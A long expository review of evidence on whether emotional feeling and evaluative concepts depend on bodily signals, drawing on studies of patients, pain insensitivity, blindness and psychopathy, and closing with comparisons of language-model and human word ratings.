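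## How much does human feeling depend on signals from the body?

William James gave a radical answer in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), arguing that emotions are feelings of bodily changes. In his example, the sight of a bear first makes the heart race and the limbs tremble, and fear is the feeling of those changes, whereas common sense holds that we feel frightened and then run. For his main argument, James asked readers to imagine being furious without the flushed face, the clenched teeth, the heaving chest and the urge to hit someone. He thought only a cool opinion that somebody deserved punishment would remain.

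A language model might be able to form something like that cool opinion. James allowed that a person with no bodily feelings could still see the bear and "judge it best to run". He also thought that expert critics often work this way, seeing exactly what is wrong with a painting while feeling very little, whereas a sentimental visitor may be deeply moved by a bad one. So even if James was right about feeling, some evaluative judgement could survive without it, although the critics he described had felt a great deal before long familiarity dulled them.

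### Cannon's objections

In *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, the physiologist Walter Cannon (1927) argued against both James and Carl Lange, a Danish doctor with a similar theory. Charles Sherrington had cut the spinal cords and vagus nerves of several dogs, so that their brains had no connection with the heart, lungs, stomach or other internal organs. One of the dogs still showed anger, joy, disgust and fear as clearly as before. Cannon and two colleagues removed the entire sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for danger and exertion, from several cats. The cats still hissed, growled and raised a paw at a barking dog, and the only thing missing was that their hair did not stand on end.

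Cannon also argued that the organs respond too slowly and too uniformly to be the source of emotional feeling. People can react emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds, but their sweat glands take about three seconds to start responding. Fever, cold and low blood sugar cause many of the same internal changes as fear and rage, yet they don't feel like either. Siegel and colleagues later found that bodily responses overlap between emotions, which supports Cannon's point about uniformity. A follower of James could reply that his theory also includes the muscles of the face and limbs, which react much faster than glands.

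Another objection came from injections of adrenaline, which make the heart pound and the hands shake. The Spanish doctor Gregorio Marañón found that most people he injected did not become afraid. They said things like "I feel as if afraid", and one reported feeling calm, yet as if after a great fright. A few felt a real emotion, usually sorrow, in some cases only after Marañón had talked to them about their sick children or dead parents. The body's agitation seems to have strengthened a feeling that already had a cause.

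Cannon admitted that nobody knew whether the dogs and cats felt anything. James had met the same difficulty with a human case. He thought the best test of his theory would be a person who had lost all internal and external sensation, and he learned of a 15-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who could sense the world only through one eye and one ear. The boy seemed ashamed when he soiled his bed, quarrelled with the hospital attendants and feared punishment. James replied that the doctor had seen only the boy's behaviour and had never asked whether he had the feelings too. James wrote that his theory would fall if a future patient reported the same feelings as before.

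### Routes from the body to the brain

Signals from the body reach the brain by several routes. Many nerve fibres from the heart, lungs and gut run in the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord and enters the brainstem. There they end in a cluster of cells called the nucleus of the solitary tract. Other fibres, including most of those that carry pain and temperature from below the neck, go up the spinal cord. Both routes continue, largely through the thalamus, to the insula, a region of cortex folded deep into the side of the brain. The rear of the insula receives much of this information. Nerves from the face also bypass the spinal cord, and hormones reach the brain in the blood.

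In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced part of this system by speeding up the hearts of mice. The faster heartbeat raised activity in the nucleus of the solitary tract, the rear of the insula and a brainstem area involved in stress. Areas for hearing and vision showed no significant change.

Mice that have learned to fear a sound freeze when they hear it, and while frozen they breathe steadily about four times a second. Bagur, Lefort and colleagues (2021), in *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation*, showed that the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, passes this rhythm to the front of the brain. When they removed the bulbs or disrupted the rhythm, the mice started to freeze just as readily but stayed frozen for less time. The body's signal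 here helps to maintain a fear response that something else started, which fits neither James nor Cannon very well.

### Feeling after a spinal cord injury

People with spinal injuries can answer the question James wanted to ask the shoemaker's apprentice, which was whether someone without bodily sensation still feels emotion. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who had a spinal injury himself, published interviews in which 25 men with injuries at different heights of the spine compared their feelings before and after injury. Most reported weaker fear and anger, and the loss was greatest in the men with the highest injuries, who had lost sensation from most of the body. One man still shouted and swore at injustice but said his anger lacked its old heat and called it "a mental kind of anger". Many also said they had become more sentimental and cried more easily.

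James would have predicted the link with the height of the injury. But the men were remembering feelings from years earlier, and their lives had changed in other ways. A man who can no longer get into fights, for example, has fewer occasions for rage. Later studies did not confirm Hohmann's finding. In 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher compared people with spinal injuries to people with other disabilities and people with none. Many of those with spinal injuries said they felt some emotions, including fear, more strongly than before they were injured. In 1991, Bob Bermond and colleagues asked 37 patients to rate their emotions before and after injury, and also found no general weakening.

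Other evidence favours James. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022) conclude in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* that changes in emotion and thinking tend to be greater after complete spinal cord injuries and after injuries higher on the cord. For example, people with higher injuries report less arousal when they look at sexual pictures than people with lower injuries do. This is unsurprising, since sexual arousal involves the body more obviously than an emotion such as pride does.

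In 2015, Francesca Pistoia and colleagues compared people with complete spinal injuries to healthy people. The people with injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty rating their own emotional response to scenes that provoke fear or anger (summarised in Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016, *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*). Recognising anger in somebody else therefore seems to depend less on signals from below the injury than feeling angry does. This gives some support to the view that a system could apply emotion concepts without having the feelings, although these people had learned the concepts before their injuries.

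Lucci and colleagues note that many other things could have caused the difference. Depression, anxiety and chronic pain are common after spinal injuries and can all affect emotion, and the injury itself is devastating. They suggest comparing these patients with people who have had a different kind of bodily loss, such as the removal of a breast or prostate. They would also like researchers to record heart rate and sweating during the tasks, because otherwise nobody knows how strongly each patient's body was responding.

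It is unsettled how much empathy depends on signals from the body. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people of similar age and education. The participants looked at photographs of people in good, bad and neutral situations, and rated how much they felt for the person and how stirred up they were. The groups did not differ significantly on either rating. The patients scored higher on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's point of view, averaging 24.6 against 21.2. Guadagni and colleagues suggest that the patients reason their way to an understanding of other people's feelings instead of sharing them. But the photograph ratings give little support for this, since the patients reported as much feeling as the healthy participants. Only seven of the 20 patients had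 complete injuries, so most still had some sensation below the injury.

Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, found the opposite on the same questionnaire. Their 15 patients averaged 16.4 for seeing other points of view, against 20.6 for 15 healthy people, and also scored lower for concern about others. When they sorted pictures of a hand into painful and painless, they were as accurate as the healthy group but took about 150 milliseconds longer on the painful ones. The patients who found their chronic pain most unpleasant showed the least concern for others. Pain may therefore explain more of the result than missing signals from the body do. With groups this small, it's also possible that neither study's result applies to spinal injuries in general.

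### When the body responds less

Pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that usually begins in middle age or later, destroys the nerves that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. Patients can still feel a pounding heart, but fear no longer causes one. In 2001, Hugo Critchley and colleagues found that a small group of these patients reported slightly duller emotions than healthy people. In a 2004 study by Hannah Heims, Critchley and others, such patients recognised facial expressions and understood other people's thoughts about as well as healthy people. They also did well at the Iowa gambling task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that players need sweating and a quickening pulse to steer them away from the bad decks. Damasio could answer that their brains used the "as if" loop.

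Researchers can test whether feeling depends on signals from the body by using drugs to weaken the body's response. In *The role of the peripheral and central adrenergic system*, de Vos, Schruers and colleagues (2024) gave 34 healthy volunteers two different beta-blockers and a placebo in separate sessions. One beta-blocker acts mainly outside the brain, while the other also enters it. The volunteers then took two deep breaths of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which causes a short burst of panic. Both drugs lowered heart rate and systolic blood pressure, but the volunteers felt as much fear and discomfort as with the placebo.

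This is a better test than most, because each person served as their own comparison and nobody's life had changed between sessions. But it doesn't rule out James's view. The drugs lowered heart rate throughout, but it still rose about as much during the panic as it did with the placebo, so the brain could have detected the rise. The drugs also didn't relieve the feeling of suffocation, which is probably the most frightening part of breathing carbon dioxide.

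Some signals from inside the body can apparently cause fear without the amygdala, the brain region that many people think of as the source of fear. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* describes a study by Feinstein and colleagues of three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Such damage can leave a person unafraid of snakes or horror films, yet all three had panic attacks after inhaling carbon dioxide.

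People with Parkinson's disease can also judge the emotional content of pictures despite a weaker bodily response. In *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease*, patients sweated less than healthy people when they saw unpleasant and highly arousing pictures, but they could still tell which pictures were pleasant or unpleasant, and which were calm or arousing.

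### Faster hearts and forced smiles

The clearest evidence that bodily signals can change emotional behaviour comes from a study in which Hsueh and colleagues sped up the hearts of mice. They used a virus to make the heart muscle sensitive to light, then fitted the mice with vests that flashed light through the skin of the chest. The light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute, well above its usual rate, for half a second out of every two seconds.

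The mice didn't seem to mind the racing heart itself. They spent as much time in a chamber where the light set their hearts racing as in one where it stayed off. But on a raised maze with some walled arms and some open ones, they stayed in the walled arms more than the 16 comparison mice did. When thirsty mice pressed a lever for water, the racing heart made no difference until the researchers added a mild shock to one press in ten. The comparison mice then carried on much as before, while the mice with racing hearts slowed down, and three of the eight never finished the session. Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within its normal range, had no such effect on behavior in the maze.

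The researchers then switched off the rear of the insula while the hearts were racing. All six of these mice finished the lever task, compared with one of six whose insulas were still working. Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex didn't help. So the heart's signal passed through the insula, or at least needed it, and it made the mice more cautious only when they faced a risk. This resembles Marañón's patients, in whom adrenaline produced sorrow when they had something sad to think about. But nobody can ask the mice whether they felt anxious, so Cannon's admission about his cats applies here too.

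*Mapping the emotional homunculus with fMRI* describes research in which people who received false information that their hearts had sped up found neutral faces more emotionally intense. Beliefs about the body can therefore have some of the effects on feeling that James attributed to the body itself.

Psychologists have tested the face's role in feeling more than any other part of James's theory. In 1988, Fritz Strack and colleagues had students hold a pen in their mouths while they rated cartoons. Those who held it between their teeth, which pulls the face into something like a smile, rated the cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale than those who held it with their lips. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with almost 1,900 people and found a difference of only 0.03 points.

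In 2022, Nicholas Coles and colleagues published a larger study of 3,878 people in 19 countries, which tested other methods as well as the pen. People felt somewhat happier when they copied a smiling photograph or moved their cheeks and lips into a smile on instruction, but the pen again gave no clear result. Smiling can therefore probably lift a person's mood a little. People who copy a smile may also guess what the experimenter wants, but the researchers tried to disguise the study's purpose, and the effect remained in people who seemed unaware of that purpose.

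Smiling has a small effect on feeling, but people seem able to feel normally without moving their faces. According to *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, a patient whose face was paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome reported normal feelings. People with Möbius syndrome, who are usually born unable to move their faces, also report normal feelings, and they recognise other people's expressions normally.

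### Counting heartbeats

If feeling depends on bodily signals, people who sense those signals more accurately might feel emotions more intensely. In 1994, Pedro Montoya and Rainer Schandry found such a pattern. According to Lucci and colleagues, people with spinal injuries perceived their heartbeats less accurately than healthy people and had less intense emotions, and the two measures were correlated.

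Researchers usually measure this accuracy with a task that Schandry introduced in 1981. Participants sit still and silently count their heartbeats for a set time, without taking their pulse, while a machine records the real number. A common way to score the task is:

accuracy = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| / recorded beats

Suppose a woman's heart beats 50 times in 45 seconds. If she feels 40 of the beats, she scores 0.80. Her brother, whose heart also beats 50 times, feels none of the beats. But he knows that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute, so he guesses 52 and scores 0.96.

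Critics think that many people do roughly what the brother does. In a 1999 experiment, Sabine Windmann and colleagues changed the rate of patients' pacemakers, and the number of beats the patients reported hardly changed. Other researchers have found that counts fall sharply when they tell participants to report only the beats they feel. In an alternative task, participants judge whether a series of tones is in time with their heart. Guessing the heart rate doesn't help, but many people can't do the task at all.

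A correlation between heartbeat counting and emotion is therefore hard to interpret, since people with high scores may just be good at estimating the count. Still, *Mapping the emotional homunculus with fMRI* reports suggestive evidence that in people who track their hearts well, changes in heart rate are more closely linked to how stirring they find a picture, but not to how pleasant they find it. If that holds up, the heart contributes more to arousal than to valence. Someone who misses the heart's signals might then be less upset by watching a person get beaten up, but just as sure that it is bad.

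### Colouring in the body

Maps of bodily sensation look like more direct evidence. In 2014, Lauri Nummenmaa and colleagues asked about 700 people to colour outlines of a body to show where they felt more or less activity during each emotion. Participants reported more activity in the chest, head and arms during anger, and less in the limbs during sadness. Finns and Taiwanese people produced similar maps. Later studies also mapped moral reactions. *Mapping Emotional Feeling in the Body* (Daikoku, Minatoya and Tanaka, 2025) reports that people place their reactions to harm and unfairness mainly in the chest, and those to violations of purity in the gut.

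Body maps of emotion show where people say they feel things, which may differ from where the body changes. Ojala, Suvilehto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Bodily maps of emotions and pain* that a coloured chest could reflect the heart, the muscles or the breathing, because people can't separate these sensations. Their participants coloured what they typically felt during an emotion, so they relied on memory and perhaps on common sayings. Lahnakoski's group derived consistent maps from written language, which suggests that people could produce much of the pattern without consulting their bodies.

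The maps reflect more than figures of speech. Daikoku and colleagues describe a study in which heat-sensitive cameras showed the skin warming and cooling in patterns that broadly matched people's maps. Ojala and colleagues found that 118 people with chronic pain drew weaker maps of emotion than 118 people of the same age and sex without it, a difference that is hard to explain if everyone is only repeating sayings. But skin temperature is only one measure, so the match doesn't show that each emotion has its own bodily program.

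### People who once had every signal

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotional feeling "rather overwhelming". The studies of patients can't support so strong a claim, because none of these patients has lost every bodily signal. A spinal injury spares the vagus nerve, so a woman whose cord is severed at the neck still gets signals from her heart, lungs and stomach. She also gets signals from the nerves of her face and the hormones in her blood. If she feels as much fear as before, James could say that enough of her body is still connected to produce it. Sherrington's dogs had lost the vagus as well, but they couldn't describe what they felt.

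The patients with spinal injuries or autonomic failure had also felt things normally for years before their illness or injury. Their brains had learned what a racing heart is like and may be able to recreate the pattern without it, as Damasio's "as if" loop allows. Their cases therefore don't show that a person could learn what feelings are like without ever having had signals from the body. People with Möbius syndrome are a partial exception, because most of them never had signals from a moving face. But they had hearts, lungs and stomachs from the start, as did people born unable to feel pain.

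No human case shows what a mind would be like if it had never received signals from a body, so we can't learn from these patients whether such a mind could feel fear. Their cases do show that people can still recognise fear and anger in others, and tell good scenes from bad ones, when their own bodily responses are weak or partly cut off. To find out whether someone could learn to do this without ever having had the feeling, we have to look at people who have lacked it since birth.

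## Do people who lack a feeling lack the concept?

People born unable to feel pain are in much the same position as Mary before her accident. They have congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare and usually inherited condition in which the nerve fibres that detect injury don't develop or don't work. In Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, a neurologist interviews Paul, who is 34 and thinks he has broken bones hundreds of times. As a boy, he was caught by his father trying to pull out his own teeth with pliers because he had heard that the tooth fairy paid a pound for each one. Paul says he finds it hard to show empathy for people in pain because he has never felt pain himself.

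### Judging other people's pain

Paul's difficulty may not be typical. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested 12 people with the condition and a larger comparison group. The patients didn't flinch or grimace at pinpricks, hard pinches or heat of 50°C, but they could still judge much about other people's pain.

In one test, participants read descriptions of painful events, and rated the pain from 1 to 10. *Misery and Empathy* (2006) gives two examples, a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of how much these events hurt other people matched the comparison group's. They were also about as likely as anyone else to see pain in a facial expression. But when they watched video clips of accidents with no visible grimace or audible cry, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, they rated the accidents as significantly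 less painful than the comparison group did. Their ratings also varied more, and they felt less upset while watching.

This makes sense if the patients learned about pain mainly from what other people say and show. People often complain about dentists but rarely discuss how much it hurts to fall forward on a treadmill, as shown in another clip. McDowell's followers would expect this sort of failure on unfamiliar cases. However, the patients' own injuries may also have misled them. Paul once jumped off the garage roof, broke both legs and loved his weeks in hospital. Someone with memories like that has reason to think a bad fall doesn't matter much, whereas a language model has only other people's accounts of falling.

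Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't need normal experience of pain to recognise it in others or empathise with them, but may greatly underestimate it when the other person doesn't look or sound hurt. With only twelve patients, the correlation is weak evidence, but it suggests that emotional empathy can partly make up for the missing sensation.

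Danziger later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people as they watched injuries and pained faces (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*). The insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which researchers associate with pain, became active in both groups. Because the patients can't feel pain, this activity may reflect how distressing the scene is, rather than the observer's own pain circuits replaying the other person's pain, as many researchers had thought. More activity in these regions correlated with more bodily arousal in the healthy group, but not in the patients. The patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in areas that people use to take someone else's point of view. The patients seem to have reached similar judgements with less help from their bodies. In *Walking a fine line*, Newton (2013) concludes that doctors can feel for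 patients whose pains they have never had.

The patients probably draw on other kinds of suffering. Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients*, describe five adults with one genetic form of the condition who felt itches and a normal range of emotions, including painful ones. Paul has lost relatives and knows grief well. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient* describes a 32-year-old woman who had broken bones and burned herself badly without feeling pain. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car crash, she had an intense headache, the only pain of her life. Her description met the standard criteria for a tension headache, so she apparently knew enough about pain to describe it the first time she felt it.

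People who have never felt pain can therefore apply the concept well in most cases and explain why a dentist uses anaesthetic. As a group, they also scored normally for emotional empathy, which is some evidence that they care about others. But they don't know what bodily pain is like, and their judgement is less accurate when the injury is their only evidence.

### Pain that doesn't bother the person who feels it

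Anna H., a 73-year-old saleswoman, arrived at a Vienna clinic in August 1927 after an apparent stroke. Jahn and Steinberg (2020) describe her case in *Die Schmerzasymbolie*. To test her response to pain, the doctors pricked her, pinched her and held a flame to her finger. She noticed all of it and said that it hurt, but she thanked them and lifted her skirt to offer a place on her thigh. She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with a needle, apparently out of curiosity.

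Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel called the condition pain asymbolia. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) later described six patients who didn't pull away from painful stimuli and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. All six had damage to the insula, but that can't be the whole explanation. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who still felt the emotional side of pain despite damage to the insula on both sides.

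In *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine), David Bain argues that people with asymbolia feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. The patients say they feel it, and they presumably understand the word "pain" because they had ordinary pains before their brain damage. Griffith and Kind (2024) disagree in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, pointing out that there are few cases, that many of the patients had trouble with language, and that some said a pinprick didn't hurt. Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, which would explain why one of Stengel's patients recognised the horn of an approaching truck but didn't get out of the way.

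On Bain's or Klein's view, these patients can still apply the concept of pain to themselves and know what the sensation is like, but they no longer care about damage to their own bodies. The tests don't show whether Anna H. would have been equally untroubled by a flame on somebody else's finger. Her case also complicates Kahane's claim that Mary's first pain would teach her that pain is bad. If Anna H. was in pain, the sensation alone doesn't teach this, because the pain also has to be unpleasant. A robot that could register damage in great detail might likewise learn nothing about why damage matters.

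### What people born blind know about colour

Colour is a less direct comparison than pain, because red isn't good or bad. But people blind from birth lack a whole kind of experience, and researchers have tested in some detail what they can learn without it. John Locke thought a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow and mistakenly suppose that yellow is a texture.

Barratt summarises a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues that found otherwise. Blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. Yet both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and made similar predictions about objects they had never heard of. The blind participants had missed some individual facts but understood how colour works, which they almost certainly learned through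 language.

Blind people don't seem to learn about appearance mainly by memorising what sighted people tell them. In a 2019 study, Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The blind and sighted participants agreed fairly well about size, shape and skin texture but disagreed most about colour, which sighted people find easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues think the blind participants worked out much of the rest from the kind of animal. Someone can infer that an animal has feathers from knowing it is a bird, but can't infer in the same way that an elephant is grey.

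Some gaps remain even where inference helps. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted participants both said that elephants and rhinos are larger than cows and bears, but only sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The paper also describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when asked to sort them into groups. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people share most of their knowledge of everyday things and differ most about animals. That seems reasonable, since blind people can learn about a tool like a hammer by handling it but rarely have that chance with an animal like a bear.

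People can even learn some odd associations through language. People tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow, and Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found the same tendency, though weaker, in people blind from early in life. Blind and sighted people may also store colour knowledge differently. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which similarities between colours showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people, but in areas related to language in blind people.

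A blind woman can't apply "red" by looking, but she can often apply it by inference and explain why stop signs are all the same colour. She doesn't know what red looks like, and that gap has little to do with caring.

Cruelty seems easier to learn this way than colour, because people give reasons for calling an act cruel. You can work out that a prank was cruel from what the prankster knew and how the victim felt. But it may be hard to infer how bad a particular discomfort is from other facts, just as it is hard to infer the colour of an elephant. This is another reason to expect a language model to have more trouble with dull, seldom-mentioned discomforts than with cruelty in general.

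### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopaths lie, exploit people and hurt them with little guilt or concern. They seem to be an ideal test of whether moral concepts require moral feelings, and sentimentalists have often used them as one.

Much of the argument goes back to a small study that James Blair published in 1995. He interviewed ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals about moral wrongs, such as one child hitting another, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. He asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The psychopaths tended to say that both kinds of act would still be wrong. Blair had expected them to say that hitting would be fine with permission, which most small children deny. He suggested that the psychopaths wanted to look reformed because they hoped to be released. They also mentioned the victim's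 welfare less often than the other offenders did when they explained why an act was wrong.

If Blair's guess was right, his test couldn't show whether the psychopaths knew the difference. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) therefore changed the task. They gave 109 prisoners a list of 16 acts and told them that eight would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. The prisoners had to say which eight, so they couldn't make a good impression by condemning everything. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how accurately they chose. Some components of psychopathy predicted it, but so did IQ.

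In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser asked 14 psychopathic offenders, a group of other offenders and a group of healthy people about dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups thought it less acceptable to cause the harm through physical contact, and the psychopaths' judgements followed the same pattern as everyone else's. This is stronger evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong than that they don't care, because Cima and colleagues measured judgements and inferred the lack of caring mainly from what psychopaths are known to do outside the laboratory.

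A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld suggests that Cima's view is close to the truth. People who scored higher on psychopathy gave slightly more unusual answers to moral dilemmas (a correlation of about 0.16) and did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning (about 0.10). The first correlation means that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people's answers. These averages could hide bigger problems among the most psychopathic people, but they are much smaller than we would expect if psychopathic people couldn't tell right from wrong.

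Psychopaths seem able to apply moral concepts nearly as well as other people, though they may be somewhat worse at explaining them in terms of the victim. Their main deficit is in caring. Prinz could reply that they use "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong, and testing how they sort cases couldn't refute that. But psychopaths no longer provide good evidence that someone needs normal moral feelings to sort cases correctly. They also aren't a clean test of whether someone could do it without those feelings, because their guilt and sympathy may be weak rather than absent.

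### Damage to the front of the brain

Psychopathy usually develops over a lifetime, whereas damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, can change an adult abruptly. Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain patients with this kind of damage. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio described one such patient, known as EVR, who lost his job, savings and marriage after surgeons removed a brain tumour.

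Saver and Damasio asked EVR to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict how events would turn out and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio later wrote that EVR listed plenty of sensible options, then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. EVR could apply and explain social and moral concepts, and he had decades of ordinary feelings to remember. He seems to have lost the ability to turn a good judgement into a decision.

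In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues found a change in the judgements themselves. They gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage in this area, 12 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In one dilemma, soldiers will find and kill a group of villagers unless someone smothers a crying baby. The six patients were more willing than the others to approve of such acts. They judged most other cases normally, including cases of harm that everybody found easy to condemn. Losing an emotional response may therefore alter verdicts when that response conflicts with saving more lives. It's hard to call this a misuse of the concept "wrong", though, because many moral philosophers would also approve of smothering the baby.

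All these patients had learned right from wrong before the damage. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence, but they stole, lied and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of social and moral reasoning. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people with early damage were more willing than others to approve of selfish acts, such as breaking a moral rule for their own benefit.

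This is the best evidence from patients that someone who never has normal emotional responses may fail to learn moral concepts. It comes from very few people, and their injuries may have disrupted more than feeling. Another possible explanation is that a child who doesn't mind being told off has little reason to pay attention to why adults disapprove, and so may not learn the rules. That wouldn't apply to a language model, because training changes its network after every wrong prediction, whether or not it feels anything about the error.

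### Trouble naming your own feelings

People with alexithymia find it hard to identify and describe their own emotions. A man with alexithymia may notice that his stomach is tight but be unable to say whether he is angry, frightened or ill. If people use their own feelings to learn emotion concepts, alexithymia should also make it harder to recognise emotions in others.

Richard Cook and colleagues found some support for this in 2013. They showed people pictures of faces that blended two expressions, such as surprise and fear. People with more alexithymia were no worse at telling whether two pictures were the same, but they were less consistent about which emotion they saw. They had trouble applying emotion concepts to faces they could see normally.

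The cause could also run the other way, with a poor grasp of emotion concepts making feelings hard to identify. Someone who never learned a clear difference between "anxious" and "angry" would struggle to label both a friend's face and his own churning stomach. The theory of constructed emotion predicts roughly this. People with alexithymia also have feelings, so they aren't examples of learning a concept without the feeling. They may show that having a feeling isn't enough to know which feeling it is.

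### Lacking one feeling and lacking all of them

None of these people lacked feeling in general. Danziger's patients had never been in pain, but they knew grief, fear and disappointment, and could ask themselves whether a broken leg was something like those. The link between empathy and pain ratings suggests that they did. If a language model has no feelings at all, it can't draw on other feelings in this way, so the patients' case doesn't show that it could learn the concept of pain.

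These cases are evidence against the narrower claim that each evaluative concept requires its own particular feeling. Someone can use "painful" competently without ever having been in pain, and psychopaths can usually pick out moral wrongs despite feeling little guilt. Anyone who still thinks a model can't learn "cruel" has to argue that a learner needs some feelings, though perhaps not the obvious ones. This weaker claim is harder to test on people, because no one has grown up without any feelings and then told us what they understood.

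A model also has the advantage of learning from far more testimony than the patients do. Paul has heard perhaps a few thousand people talk about pain, while a model has been trained on descriptions by millions, including doctors, torture victims and people with everyday injuries. To begin to check whether so much testimony can make up for having no feelings to compare it with, we can ask models for the same sorts of ratings that researchers collect from people.

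## How closely language models match human ratings of feeling and sensation

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, for instance by how pleasant each word is or how strongly they experience what it names through sensations inside the body. They publish the average ratings as word norms. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and measure how closely its answers match those averages.

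Most of the comparisons use two sets of ratings of English words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 words on scales that include valence and arousal. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words from 0 to 5 on eleven scales. Six of these measure how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, including interoception, and the other five measure how strongly they experience it by moving a particular part of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

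### Comparing hunger, grief and a chair

Suppose that people and a model gave three words these made-up ratings.

| Word | Inner sensation (people) | Inner sensation (model) | Vision (people) | Vision (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hunger | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| grief | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| chair | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A rank correlation compares the order in which people and the model place the words. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words, the formula is:

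ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For inner sensation, people and the model both rank hunger first, grief second and the chair last. Every d is 0, so the correlation is 1, even though the model gave grief only a 2. If the model had ranked grief above hunger, both ranks would be off by one and the correlation would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A fully reversed order would give −1.

The order for vision also matches perfectly, but people's ratings put grief close to hunger, while the model's put it close to the chair. Researchers detect this mismatch by treating each word's ratings as a point in space and measuring the distance between every pair of words. In people's ratings, grief is 1.4 from hunger and 5 from the chair, and in the model's ratings these two distances are swapped. Hunger and the chair are 6.4 apart in both. The full table of distances is called a similarity matrix, and the rank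 correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.5.

### Four models and 4,442 words

The best-known comparison is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It covers about 4,442 words and four models from 2022 to 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions as the human raters. The models kept replying that they had no body when given the Lancaster questions about how strongly they experienced something, so the researchers asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead.

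The models agreed closely with people about valence, with rank correlations from 0.78 for PaLM to 0.93 for GPT-4. For arousal, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini all scored about 0.65. Agreement was generally weaker for the senses and weakest for movement. In the similarity matrices, OpenAI's models scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the seven scales that Xu and colleagues call non-sensorimotor, but about 0.21 lower on movement. Google's models scored more than 0.2 lower on both.

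People also disagree with one another, so the researchers compared how closely the models agreed with individual raters to how closely the raters agreed among themselves. Each comparison in the table covers one model on one scale.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons | Model not detectably below people | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (valence, arousal and five others) | 28 | 16 | 7 |
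| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 | 2 |

On valence, all four models agreed with individual raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. This test is easier to pass than it sounds. Each person's ratings contain quirks, so the average opinion tends to agree with individuals better than they agree with each other. A model that has learned from millions of writers probably gives something closer to that average.

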